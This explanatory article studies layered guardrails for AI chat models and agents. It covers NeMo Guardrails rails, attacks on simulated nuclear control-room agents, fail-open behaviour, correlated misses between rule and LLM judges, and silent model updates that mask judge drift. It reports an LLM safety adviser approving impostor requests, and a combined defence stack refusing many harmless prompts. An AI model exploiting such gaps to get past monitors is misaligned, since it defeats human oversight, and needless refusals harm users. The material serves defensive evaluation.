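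A rail's name doesn't always show whether the rail can rewrite text. Nine of the 32 input flows can change the user's message, and nine of the 35 output flows can change the model's answer. One of these nine output flows is called "injection detection", which sounds like a check that only allows or blocks text.

### Parallel rails

NVIDIA added parallel execution to NeMo Guardrails in version 0.15.0 as an alternative to the default sequence. Developers turn it on separately for input and output rails. When no rail blocks, the user waits only as long as the slowest rail takes, instead of the total time for all of them. But the judge starts running even on messages that a rule is about to block.

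On both engines, the first parallel rail to block determines the result, without waiting for the others. If two judges run on remote servers, the rail that blocks may be the one with the faster connection at the time. The operator also may not get verdicts from the slower rails.

Parallel execution is riskier when a rail changes the text. NVIDIA warns that such changes to the input can give erroneous results because of race conditions, where the outcome depends on which operation finishes first, and recommends sequential mode instead. In the alcohol example, the mask and the judge would start together. The judge would block the request if it read the message before the mask replaced the date, but allow it if it read the message afterward, so the same message could get different verdicts even though neither check had changed.

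The two engines handle this differently, as NVIDIA describes:

| Situation | LLMRails | IORails |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel mode with a rail that rewrites text | Runs the rails in parallel as requested | Runs all input and output rails in sequence and issues a warning |
| A rail's code raises an error | Usually returns an internal-error response | Usually blocks and marks the result as a failure |
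| A configuration with checks on retrieved passages | Runs them | Can't run it; LLMRails takes over by default |

IORails can also start the main model while the input rails are still running, which NVIDIA calls speculative generation. The engine holds the answer until the input rails finish and discards it if they block the message. If 2% of requests are unsafe, the main model generates some text for them that nobody receives, but the other 98% get their answers sooner. IORails turns the feature off when an input rail rewrites text, because the main model would otherwise start from the original text.

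### Checking an answer while it streams

Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. Input rails run before the first word appears, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.iorails*, the reference page for the engine's code. Output rails have to check the answer in pieces, and the `stream_first` setting determines whether each piece goes first to the user or to the rails.

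With the setting on, the user receives each piece immediately and the rails check it afterwards. If the rails find a violation, the engine sends an error and stops, but the user may already have read the offending text. With the setting off, the rails check each piece before the engine releases it, which delays the display.

An example configuration from NVIDIA shows users text before checking it. The rails check the answer in pieces of 200 tokens, along with 50 tokens of earlier context. At 50 tokens a second, a user could see about four seconds of text before the first check begins. Even if each piece is checked before the user sees it, a judge that receives 250 tokens can't connect them with something much earlier in the answer. An operator who measured the judge's error rates on complete answers should expect different rates on pieces.

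Masking is even harder with streaming, because a rail can't change text that has already been sent. NVIDIA allows a rewriting output rail with streaming only if `stream_first` is off and the pieces of streamed text don't overlap. Without overlap, though, a mask could miss a phone number split between two pieces. According to NVIDIA's description of rail decisions, however, rewrites aren't applied to streamed output at all. An operator who relies on masking should turn streaming off or carefully test the two together.

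### Ten layers in a fixed order

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, made the order part of the design. Their benchmark simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant, run by a team of five AI agents. Attackers send messages through four channels, such as supposed notices from a supplier, and succeed if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions. Operators of the simulation can switch on up to ten guardrail layers, which always run in this order:

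1. a check of the sender's signature
2. a policy on which roles may take which class of action
3. approval by two persons for high-impact actions
4. a required citation of the relevant procedure
5. mandatory disclosure when a request claims to be urgent
6. a lock on changes to procedure documents
7. a veto channel for a safety adviser, which is a language model
8. a lock that forbids disabling safety systems and certain alarms
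9. a limit on messages per sender
10. a composite setting that switches on the whole stack.

Dependencies between the layers determine part of the order. Classification has to come first because the policy, the two-person rule and the procedure check all use an action's authority class. The simulator won't start if someone enables a layer without the one it depends on. This is useful because a policy check with no class to look up might find no violation and let everything through.

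The lock comes after the adviser for a different reason. In one mode, the senior operator can override the adviser's veto, and Lee and colleagues wanted to ensure that overriding it could never authorise a forbidden action. The lock's position affects the decision only if a later step can reverse an earlier one. When that is possible, the check that nobody may overrule belongs at the end.

The paper is inconsistent about where the lock runs. Its appendix places the lock after the adviser, but its discussion of the results has the lock stopping forbidden operations before any language model is involved. The appendix also numbers some layers differently, so the list above follows the names in the main text. If blocks are final, the lock would stop the same actions in either position, but running it first would avoid a call to the adviser. Similarly, the message limit runs ninth, which is too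 late to prevent a flood of messages from using up the adviser's time.

Lee and colleagues tested only this order, so they can't show that it is better than another. They also compared using all the optional layers with using none, in about 290 sessions for each combination of model and setting. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini running the plant, attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions without the layers and 20.2% with them. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 36.4% without them and 38.5% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

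Their suggested explanation is that the layers act on structured output, such as a formal action request, and Claude Haiku more often wrote harmful instructions as ordinary prose. The classification step would then have had nothing to classify, and the layers that depend on it nothing to check. If so, this is another case where the guardrail treats finding no match as clearance, and reordering the later layers wouldn't help.

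The adviser's effect also depended on the model. When the plant started in a normal state with all layers on, adding the adviser cut the rate of successful attacks from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4 mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% with Claude Haiku. The adviser used the same model as the operators, and the Claude version approved many requests from impostors that the GPT version rejected. Each figure comes from 72 sessions, and Lee and colleagues caution that the largest differences need repeated runs.

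### When a check doesn't answer

A judge can time out, lose its connection or return output the stack can't interpret. The stack can then let the case through (fail open), block it (fail closed) or escalate it to a person.

Suppose the judge is unavailable for 1% of 10,000 messages, and 2 of those 100 messages are attacks. With Red Hat's error rates and independent errors, a stack that blocks if either check blocks would have these results during the outage:

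- Failing open lets through about 1.4 more attacks than usual, because only the regular expressions remain.
- Failing closed blocks about 93 more harmless messages than usual.
- Escalating sends about 96 messages to reviewers, after the regular expressions have blocked the rest.

Failing open may be reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but failing closed or escalating is easier to justify for an agent that can delete a database. The calculation assumes that failures are unrelated to content. If harmful messages are more likely than others to make the judge fail, failing open lets through more of them than calculated. Escalation requires a reviewer who can respond in time, and few chat services have one for every conversation.

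AgentTrust escalates errors to "review". Yang wrote four contracts for the software's behaviour and 13 automated tests to enforce them. The first contract requires "review", with medium risk and a confidence of 0.3, the lowest the system can assign, after a missing access key, a timeout, a network error or an unreadable reply from the judge. The second requires "review" after any unexpected error in AgentTrust itself. The third allows unmatched actions by default, and the fourth keeps rules written for a benchmark out of normal use.

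The tests cover only part of what the contracts specify. Three of the 13 tests concern the judge. Two of these remove the access key for a model provider, and the third checks that the fallback gives a descriptive reason. Of the other ten, two break AgentTrust's own components, five check the default "allow", and three check the separation of benchmark rules. None simulates a timeout or an unreadable reply, which are more likely in a running system than a missing key. A developer adopting the design should add tests in which the judge responds too late, returns half a reply or answers in the wrong format.

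Routing affects how many actions go to reviewers when the judge fails. AgentTrust sends only ambiguous actions to the judge, so only those need review during an outage. Actions that match no rule still run, as they do when the judge is working. A stack that sends every action to the judge is better protected in normal operation but creates a far longer review queue when the judge fails.

NeMo Guardrails handles failures differently depending on the component. Its connection to the F5 scanning service, which NVIDIA added in version 0.24.0, lets the operator choose whether to fail open or closed. IORails blocks after most errors, and since the same version it also blocks when an output rail fails during streaming. It records such a block separately from a policy violation.

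Errors that carry a status code from an outside server are an exception. NVIDIA notes that IORails passes these to the calling application. If the application then sends the user's message directly to the main model, the whole system fails open even though the guardrail engine didn't.

The automatic choice of engine can also delay the discovery of a fault. If a developer lists the Llama Guard rail but forgets to configure its model, IORails detects the mistake at startup and does not run the rail. By default, the toolkit then logs the reason and switches to LLMRails, where the problem appears only when a message reaches the check. If the configuration code requires IORails, the same mistake causes an error at startup.

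## Whether rules and judges miss the same cases

The joint miss rate of two layers equals the product of their individual miss rates only if their misses are independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested for independence on 1,119 labelled agent actions: the sets of 300 and 630 scenarios from the earlier AgentTrust experiments, plus the 189 realistic actions unlike those the rules were written for.

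The correct verdict is "block" for 560 of these actions, "allow" for 379 and "warn" for 180. Yang measured misses on the 560 and left out the "warn" cases. Five layers gave a verdict on every action: AgentTrust's rule layer, which now has 174 regular expressions, and four chat models acting as judges (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Yang withheld the actions' written descriptions from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the correct verdict.

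### Two pairs of layers compared

The rules missed 75 of the 560 harmful actions (13.4%), and Claude Opus missed 59 (10.5%). If their errors were independent, about 8 actions (0.134 × 0.105 = 1.4%) would get past both, and 7 did. Claude Haiku also missed 59 actions. Haiku and Opus missed 29 of the same actions, compared with about 6 expected if their errors were independent.

| Harmful actions | Rules and Opus | Haiku and Opus |
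|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 7 | 29 |
| Only the rules (or Haiku) miss | 68 | 30 |
| Only Opus misses | 52 | 30 |
| Both catch | 433 | 471 |
| Joint misses predicted by multiplication | 7.9 | 6.2 |

Opus missed 9% of the actions that the rules had missed, slightly below its overall miss rate, but it missed 49% of the actions that Haiku had missed. An operator who multiplied the two judges' overall miss rates would expect the pair to miss 1.1% of harmful actions, but the pair misses 5.2%.

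### Measuring the overlap

A common measure of overlap is the correlation φ. If *J* is the joint miss rate and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the layers' own miss rates, then

φ = (*J* − *m*₁*m*₂) / √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The measure of overlap between two layers' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the layers miss exactly the same cases. It is −0.02 for the rules and Opus, and 0.43 for Haiku and Opus.

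The φ between two layers can't reach 1 if their miss rates are very different, so it can be low even when one layer misses everything the other misses. Yang's blocklist of 50 patterns misses 85.7% of the harmful actions. If it missed every action that Opus misses, φ would still be only 0.14, because Opus catches most of the actions the blocklist misses.

Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". If *n* layers each missed a share *g* of harmful cases and erred independently, their joint miss rate would be *g*ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives

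*n* = ln *J* / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(*m*₁*m*₂). For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 10.5% and *J* is 5.2%, so *n* is 1.32. Together they provide as much protection as 1.32 independent layers of their average strength. For the rules and Opus, *n* is 2.06. It can exceed the number of layers when they miss the same cases less often than multiplication predicts.

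The lowest possible value isn't always 1. The joint miss rate can't be higher than the miss rate of the better layer, so *n* can't be lower than

ln(smallest miss rate) / ln *g*.

This floor is 1 when the layers are equally accurate and about 1.87 for the blocklist and Opus. A score of 1.9 for that pair would mean that the blocklist catches almost nothing Opus misses, even though it would look close to independence. Yang therefore reports the floor next to each score and also rescales the score so that 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence.

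### Results for all ten pairs

Because a layer can also escalate an action, Yang calculated every result twice, counting an escalation either as a catch or as a miss.

| Pair | Escalation counts as | Median φ | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge (4 pairs) | a catch | 0.002 | 1.80–2.13 |
| Rules and one judge (4 pairs) | a miss | 0.014 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Two judges (6 pairs) | a catch | 0.342 | 1.21–1.57 |
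| Two judges (6 pairs) | a miss | 0.430 | 1.22–1.44 |

The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges and for none of the pairs that included the rules. Adding more judges helped little. When escalations were counted as misses, the three Claude models were equivalent to 1.46 independent layers, and all four judges to 1.65.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Yang also ran a DeepSeek model on 431 of the harmful actions. With escalations counted as misses, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 together amounted to 1.26 layers, and DeepSeek and the rules together amounted to 1.83.

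Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar overlap on a different task, in which nine language models classified 1,000 short texts. The average φ between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the texts. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such text. Any merging rule that picks one of the nine verdicts would get all 51 wrong.

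### Why independent layers can fail together

Two judges can overlap without sharing a flaw, simply because some cases are harder than others. Yang cites Eckhardt and Lee, who proved this for software in 1985. Suppose 90% of harmful actions are easy and any judge misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and any judge misses 60%. Each judge then misses 7.8% overall, and multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.6%. But even if the judges err independently within each group, they both miss

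0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6%.

In general, the joint miss rate of two such judges equals *m*² plus the variance of the miss probability across cases. Multiplying their individual miss rates therefore underestimates the joint rate, and the gap grows as difficulty varies more across cases.

Rules can avoid this effect because the cases that are hard for them differ from those that are hard for neural judges. A regular expression catches a dangerous command if the command's text is on its list, however subtle the danger, and misses it otherwise.

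Yang tried to measure how much of the overlap in the judges' misses comes from the difficulty of the actions. Yang scored each action by how many of the other layers missed it, then checked whether two judges still failed together on actions with equal scores. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used for scoring and how escalations were counted. The rest could come from something the judges share, such as similar training data, or from aspects of difficulty that the scores don't capture.

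Disguised commands don't seem to be the cause. Yang expected them to get past two judges at once, but they did so less often than plain commands. This comparison is based on very few joint misses.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and a vote among their outputs is supposed to mask any one version's mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

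Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs. With individual failure rates *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, independence predicts that no program fails on an input with probability

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇),

and that exactly one fails with probability

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × the sum of *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ).

The remainder, 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, is the chance that two or more programs fail on the same input. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of such inputs at 127. The experiment produced 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

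The programs were individually very good. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The overlap did not come from students being taught together, since the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved both universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding can make the result wrong in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

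Knight and Leveson also warn against reading too much into results from one small program, and say that using several versions might still help, though less than the theory predicts. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combining various agents and models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entrance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 predicted. Many of the shared faults involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

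Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. About two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. Two judges with a φ of 0.43 can likewise be better than one, but it is a mistake to rely on the 1.1% calculated by multiplication.

A guardrail's written policy serves as its specification. If the policy leaves a case unclear, several judges may interpret it in the same wrong way. A person writing rules from that policy could make the same mistake, so using a different technique does not protect against a bad policy.

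### Seven defences around one chat model

Yang compares the results with those of an earlier study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), which tested seven jailbreak defences on Vicuna, a small open chat model. Two defences check surface statistics of the prompt, one is a guard model, and two are probes that read the chat model's internal activity. Another adds a prompt that encourages refusal, and the last compares the answers the model gives to altered copies of a prompt. An automated attack targeted each defence separately, trying to obtain 100 kinds of harmful answer.

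The version that Yang cites reports positive correlations for all fifteen pairs it could measure, with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. If the failures of one filter and one probe had been independent, both would have failed on 45% of the requests, but both failed on 58%.

A revised version from November 2026 interprets such figures differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack several times against the chat model with no defence. The successes of two such runs correlated at φ = 0.620. In the new measurements, φ for the fifteen pairs of defences ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, so no pair's failures clearly overlapped more than the successes of two attacks on an undefended model. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded without a defence removed 71% of the average correlation.

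The defences still fail together, so multiplying their miss rates gives the wrong combined rate. But the correlation doesn't show which of them miss the same cases, so a designer can't use it to decide which to remove. The study also provides little evidence about hand-written rules, because none of the seven defences is one.

The complete stack performed worse than the separate tests suggested. When attacked one at a time, the six defences other than the guard model all failed on the same 47% of requests. When the attack targeted the six together, it succeeded on 57%. The best single defence failed on 65%, so combining them helped, but by less than half as much as expected. An earlier version, which had a flaw in how it generated random numbers, had found no successful attack on the six-defence stack.

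Combining the defences also increased refusals of harmless prompts. When the seven defences were tested separately, the model refused 60 of 100 harmless prompts under at least one of them. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that the model had not refused under any single defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this increase to defences that change what the model generates, and therefore what other defences check. Layers that only return verdicts on the same text, like Yang's rules and judges, can't interact in this way.

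### What a layer adds to the stack

An operator choosing another layer mainly needs to know which harmful cases it would catch that the existing layers miss. Yang calls this new coverage. The effect is clear if the three Claude judges already form a stack and the operator can add GPT-5.5, the rules or both:

| Stack | Misses if escalations count as catches | Misses if escalations count as misses |
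|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| With GPT-5.5 added | 5 | 19 |
| With the rules added | 4 | 4 |
| With both added | 2 | 2 |

On their own, the rules have a higher miss rate than GPT-5.5, but adding them reduces misses at least as much as adding GPT-5.5 does. Their advantage is largest when nobody reviews escalations, because many of GPT-5.5's additional catches are escalations.

Rules can work differently from a neural judge and still add little or no coverage. The 50-pattern blocklist would catch only 2 of the Claude judges' misses, so it is far from able to replace the full rule layer. In Red Hat's small test, the 35 regular expressions added no coverage because the classifier caught every attack they did.

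#### A better rule layer that didn't help

Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud services and automated software builds. With escalations counted as misses, the pack lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it did not improve the stack, whichever three judges the stack contained. On the corpus of 189 realistic actions, all four judges already caught every harmful action that the pack newly caught.

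The equivalent-layers measure, *n*, even fell from 2.03 to 1.81 for the rules and Haiku on the 87 harmful actions in that corpus, with escalations counted as catches. The pack reduced the rules' misses from 46 to 29, but both layers still missed the same two actions, so *g* fell and *J* didn't. The extra actions the rules caught were ones Haiku already caught, so the rules' remaining misses overlapped proportionally more with Haiku's.

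In the earlier AgentTrust work, Yang explains why adding more patterns may not catch the remaining cases. Some dangerous actions can be recognised by a fixed piece of text, such as a command that deletes a whole disk. Others look the same whether or not they are harmful, as when an engineer and a thief use the same command to read a stored password. The cloud pack raised the rules' accuracy on the corpus from 48% to 56%, but left it at 29% for database actions and 50% for software packages. The gains came from dangers with recognisable text, which the judges could also read.

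The pack shows that lowering one layer's miss rate doesn't always make the stack safer, but a single pack is too little evidence to conclude that new rules never help.

#### Independence without competence

The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in this corpus, compared with about 6% in each of the other two. Yang points out that a layer with that miss rate still lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if their misses are independent. If a judge misses 10% and the rules independently miss 53%, the pair misses 5.3%. Replacing the rules with a second judge that also missed 10%, and shared half of the first judge's misses, would reduce the figure to 5%.

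Yang's comparisons between stacks support this. With escalations counted as misses, stacks that paired rules with a judge did significantly better than pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons on the 630 scenarios. On the unfamiliar corpus, they did better in only one of 12. An operator therefore can't assume that a rule layer that helps on one kind of traffic will help on another.

The checker in *CARE* shows the same dependence on the test set. Removing the rules drawn from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary programs that attackers can misuse, lowered F1 by only 0.30 percentage points on the main test. The loss was larger on a separate test made from that catalogue. Someone who saw only the main result might delete rules that matter for other traffic.

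New coverage also doesn't measure any benefit on harmless cases. When CARE consulted a language model about commands that its static checks had flagged with a warning, the false-alarm rate halved, from 1.82% to 0.91%, although F1 rose only from 84.99% to 85.64%. A judge that can clear warnings can be useful even if it finds few new attacks.

### Whether an escalation counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. Haiku escalated 17, Sonnet 12, the rules 3 and Opus 2. In Yang's study, the choice of how to score these verdicts changed five conclusions:

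| Result | Escalation counts as a catch | Escalation counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and each Claude judge | 0.15–0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 1.40–1.57 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge significantly beat two judges (630 scenarios) | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

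Counting escalations as catches favoured GPT-5.5 each time. It appeared to be by far the most accurate judge and the least like the others, largely because it escalated more often.

Neither score is right for every operator. If reviewers stop a share *r* of the harmful actions they receive, GPT-5.5's miss rate is

(8 + (1 − *r*) × 47) / 560.

Reviewers who stop 80% would bring the rate to 3.1%. If nobody answers escalations and the software eventually runs the action, *r* is zero and the rate is 9.8%. If the software instead holds every unanswered action, no harm results, but this also delays legitimate work. Yang couldn't measure *r* because the study had no reviewers. An operator can estimate it by placing known harmful actions in the review queue, preferably at busy times too, since tired reviewers may approve more of them.

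### How far the result can be trusted

In Yang's main run, the provider answered some of the Opus requests with an older model version. Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed versions. Individual miss rates changed, but with escalations counted as misses, rules and a judge together were again worth about two layers, and two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4.

Finding no correlation doesn't prove independence. Yang had planned a stricter test using the odds ratio, which compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed with the odds that it misses one they caught. A ratio of 1 means independence, and a pair passed only if the plausible range for its ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. The range was 0.37 to 1.79 for the rules and Opus, and 0.31 to 10.02 for the rules and GPT-5.5, which is compatible with a strong overlap in what those two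 miss.

A looser test, which required φ to be reliably below 0.30, did not help. All four pairs passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses clearly overlap.

The evidence is also thinner within each corpus. On the 300 scenarios, no harmful action got past both the rules and any judge, but the corpus has only 129 harmful actions. A pair that missed 2.3% of such actions would still have a 5% chance of missing none of the 129. The two kinds of pair separate clearly only when all three corpora are combined.

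All three come from the AgentTrust project. The separation was weaker on another team's collection of risky shell scripts, where the rules missed 431 of 558 scripts and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. On the scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. As in the AgentTrust results, the rules overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but the errors of rules and judges were not independent.

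The study used only general chat models as judges. Trained classifiers such as ProtectAI's rely partly on trigger words, so their misses might overlap more with those of regular expressions. There is a hint of such overlap in DeepSeek's false alarms on 246 harmless actions. DeepSeek and the rules each raised 17 false alarms and shared 6 of them, compared with about one expected if their errors were independent. This overlap is helpful when any layer can block an action, because the two layers together interrupt users 28 times instead of about 33.

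Most importantly, nobody was trying to defeat the guardrail. Yang's results cover a fixed set of actions, while an attacker can search for actions that every layer misses. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their experiment with a different automated attacker, the guard model let through 19% of attempts instead of 3%, although the new attacker made far fewer attempts. An estimate of 1.3% joint misses on ordinary test cases therefore does not predict how often a determined attacker would succeed.

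### How to test a stack

Yang, like Alotaibi and Ahmed, concludes that operators should measure the performance of the whole stack instead of calculating it from the separate scores of its parts.

1. **Collect suitable cases.** The set needs harmful and harmless cases that resemble the expected traffic and that nobody used to write the rules or adjust the judge. Labels and explanatory notes must stay hidden from the layers. When Yang showed DeepSeek the written descriptions, its misses on the unfamiliar corpus fell from 7 to none.

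2. **Run every layer on every case.** This means switching off short-circuiting and any routing that spares the judge some cases. Each layer should receive its input in the form it gets in normal operation. In Yang's study, judging actions singly instead of in batches of ten changed 10–16% of the Claude models' verdicts.

3. **Include a run without a guardrail.** Two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's defences appeared to fail in perfect unison, with a φ of 1.0 on 800 attack prompts. Neither had blocked a single prompt, so both simply passed on the chat model's own answers. Comparison with the undefended model exposes layers that do nothing.

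4. **Log each verdict separately.** The record should keep "allow", "warn", "escalate" and "block" apart, so that the operator can calculate the results with escalations counted either way.

5. **Count what each layer adds.** For every layer, this is the number of harmful cases that it alone catches and the number of harmless cases that it alone flags. Among Yang's five layers, with escalations counted as misses, the rules alone caught 17 harmful actions, since the four judges together missed 19 and the whole stack missed 2. The miss rates, φ and *n* help to explain such a count but can't replace it.

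6. **Run the complete stack.** This run uses the real order, merging rule and time limits. If its decisions differ from those calculated from the log, some layer is changing another's input or the code that joins them has a fault. People who try to get past the guardrail should test this version too.

The joint miss rate is much smaller than any single layer's miss rate, so estimating it takes more cases. If a rule layer misses 13% of harmful cases and a judge misses 10%, and their misses are independent, 100 harmful cases would produce about one joint miss, and the operator could learn almost nothing from it. Yang's 560 cases produced seven joint misses for the rules and Opus, so the plausible range for the joint miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%. To expect 50 joint misses at the observed rate, an operator would need about 4,000 harmful cases. Few companies have that many of their own, so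 their estimate of the joint miss rate will often remain rough, but the list of cases that only one layer catches is useful from the start.

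## How rules can hide the decline of a judge

A test of the complete stack measures its performance only at the time of the test. If a provider later replaces the model behind the judge, or users send different messages, the judge may start to miss attacks it once caught. The stack's overall results may hardly change as long as the rules still catch most attacks.

### Why a large decline looks small

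Consider a stack that blocks a message if either layer blocks it. Let *m* be the share of attacks that match a rule (here *m* stands for "matched", not for a miss rate), and let *r* be the share of the other attacks that the judge catches. The stack's recall is then

*m* + (1 − *m*)*r*.

If *m* stays the same, a change in *r* changes the stack's recall by only 1 − *m* times as much. In an invented example with 1,000 attacks, the rules catch 700 and the judge at first catches 80% of the other 300:

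| | Caught by rules | Caught by judge | Stack's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, familiar attacks | 700 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 94% |
| Weakened judge, familiar attacks | 700 | 180 of 300 (60%) | 88% |
| Weakened judge, new attacks | 200 | 480 of 800 (60%) | 68% |
| Original judge, new attacks | 200 | 640 of 800 (80%) | 84% |

When the judge's recall falls by 20 percentage points, the stack's recall falls by only 6. Then the attackers change their wording, and only 200 attacks match a rule. The stack's recall drops to 68%, and the operator might blame the new attacks alone. With the original judge, it would have been 84%, so the judge's earlier decline accounts for 16 points of the shortfall.

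The decline is easier to see in the stack's miss rate than in its recall. The stack's miss rate is (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*), so when the judge's miss rate doubles from 20% to 40%, the stack's also doubles, from 6% to 12%. Operators can easily count blocks, but a missed attack looks like any other allowed message. Suppose the 1,000 attacks arrive among 50,000 messages, and the stack also blocks 3% of the harmless ones. The judge's decline then reduces the number of blocks from 2,410 to 2,350, a 2.5% drop that could pass for ordinary variation. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) warn of the same problem with a single classifier in *Regime-Conditional Verification*: its block count doesn't change when new harmful content gets past it.

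The rules may even seem to improve. In the example, their share of blocked attacks rises from 74% to 80% as the judge weakens, although they catch the same 700 attacks.

### Judges that change without notice

An operator who calls a judge through a provider's API often refers to it by an alias, such as a product name without a date. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classes this as a programming defect, because the provider can change the weights, prompts and safety filters behind the alias while the operator's code stays the same.

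Yang saw such a change while testing whether rules and judges miss the same actions. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. Twelve of the 50 followed a refusal in the transcript, and two showed a sequence of versions. In the other 36, only the field that names the model behind each reply showed the change. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar corpus but only 32% of those in the 300 scenarios, so comparing Opus's results on the two would partly have meant comparing two models. Yang also requested "deepseek-chat" 1,638 times, and a model named deepseek-v4-flash answered every time.

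Recording the version may not be enough. Two of Yang's collections list the judge as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it raised 6 false alarms on 379 harmless actions in one and 76 in the other. Yang attributes the difference to collection conditions, such as how the model received the tasks. But the earlier collection had no automatic record of the version, so a different model could also have contributed.

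Outsiders can rarely check which model a provider is running. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list of the versions their aliases currently point to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation.

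In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes from the outside by querying 189 model endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. Some of these could have been hardware or software changes that made no practical difference to the answers.

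A company that runs its own copy of a judge avoids such updates, but its traffic can still change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023 and tested it on the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The researchers used votes on a website to simulate how often people used each jailbreak, so the speed of the decline is approximate.

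### What masking looks like in Yang's data

Yang's results make it possible to apply the masking formula to real verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the actions in Yang's main run, and Sonnet 4.6 judged the same actions in a later run with fixed versions. The rule layer's verdicts were identical in both comparisons. With escalations counted as catches, the figures for the 560 harmful actions are:

| | With Sonnet 4.6 | With Sonnet 5 |
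|---|---|---|
| Missed by the judge alone | 21 (3.8%) | 95 (17.0%) |
| Missed by both the rules and the judge | 1 (0.2%) | 10 (1.8%) |

If an operator had moved from the older model to the newer one, the judge's recall would have fallen by 13.2 percentage points, but the stack's by only 1.6. The rules matched 86.6% of the actions, so the judge's decline affected the stack only on the remaining 75 (13.4%). On those, the judge's recall fell from 98.7% to 86.7%, which raised the stack's misses from 1 to 10. (The single miss by both the rules and the older judge follows from Yang's equivalent-layers score for the pair.)

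Yang attributes most of the rise in Sonnet's misses to the version change, although the collection method also differed. The newer version raised only 4 false alarms, compared with 76 for the older one, so an operator who tracked only complaints about wrongly blocked actions might have welcomed the change.

No published field study appears to show rules hiding a judge's drift in a live language-model guardrail. The effect follows from arithmetic, and Yang's benchmark illustrates it, but we don't know how often it happens in deployed systems or how long it goes unnoticed.

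### What the judge's log leaves out

When a stack skips the judge after a rule matches, the judge's log contains only messages that matched no rule. In the invented example, the log includes only 300 of the 1,000 attacks. The judge catches 240 of them, and nobody knows how many of the other 700 it would have caught. Its recall on all 1,000 attacks could be anywhere from 24%, if it would have missed all 700, to 94%, if it would have caught them all.

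Editing the rules can also change the judge's logged recall when the judge itself hasn't changed. Suppose the operator adds a rule that matches 100 of the attacks the judge was already catching. The judge now receives 200 attacks and catches 140, so its logged recall falls from 80% to 70%. The stack still catches 940 attacks, but the drop could be mistaken for drift in the judge. Deleting the rule would return logged recall to 80%, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

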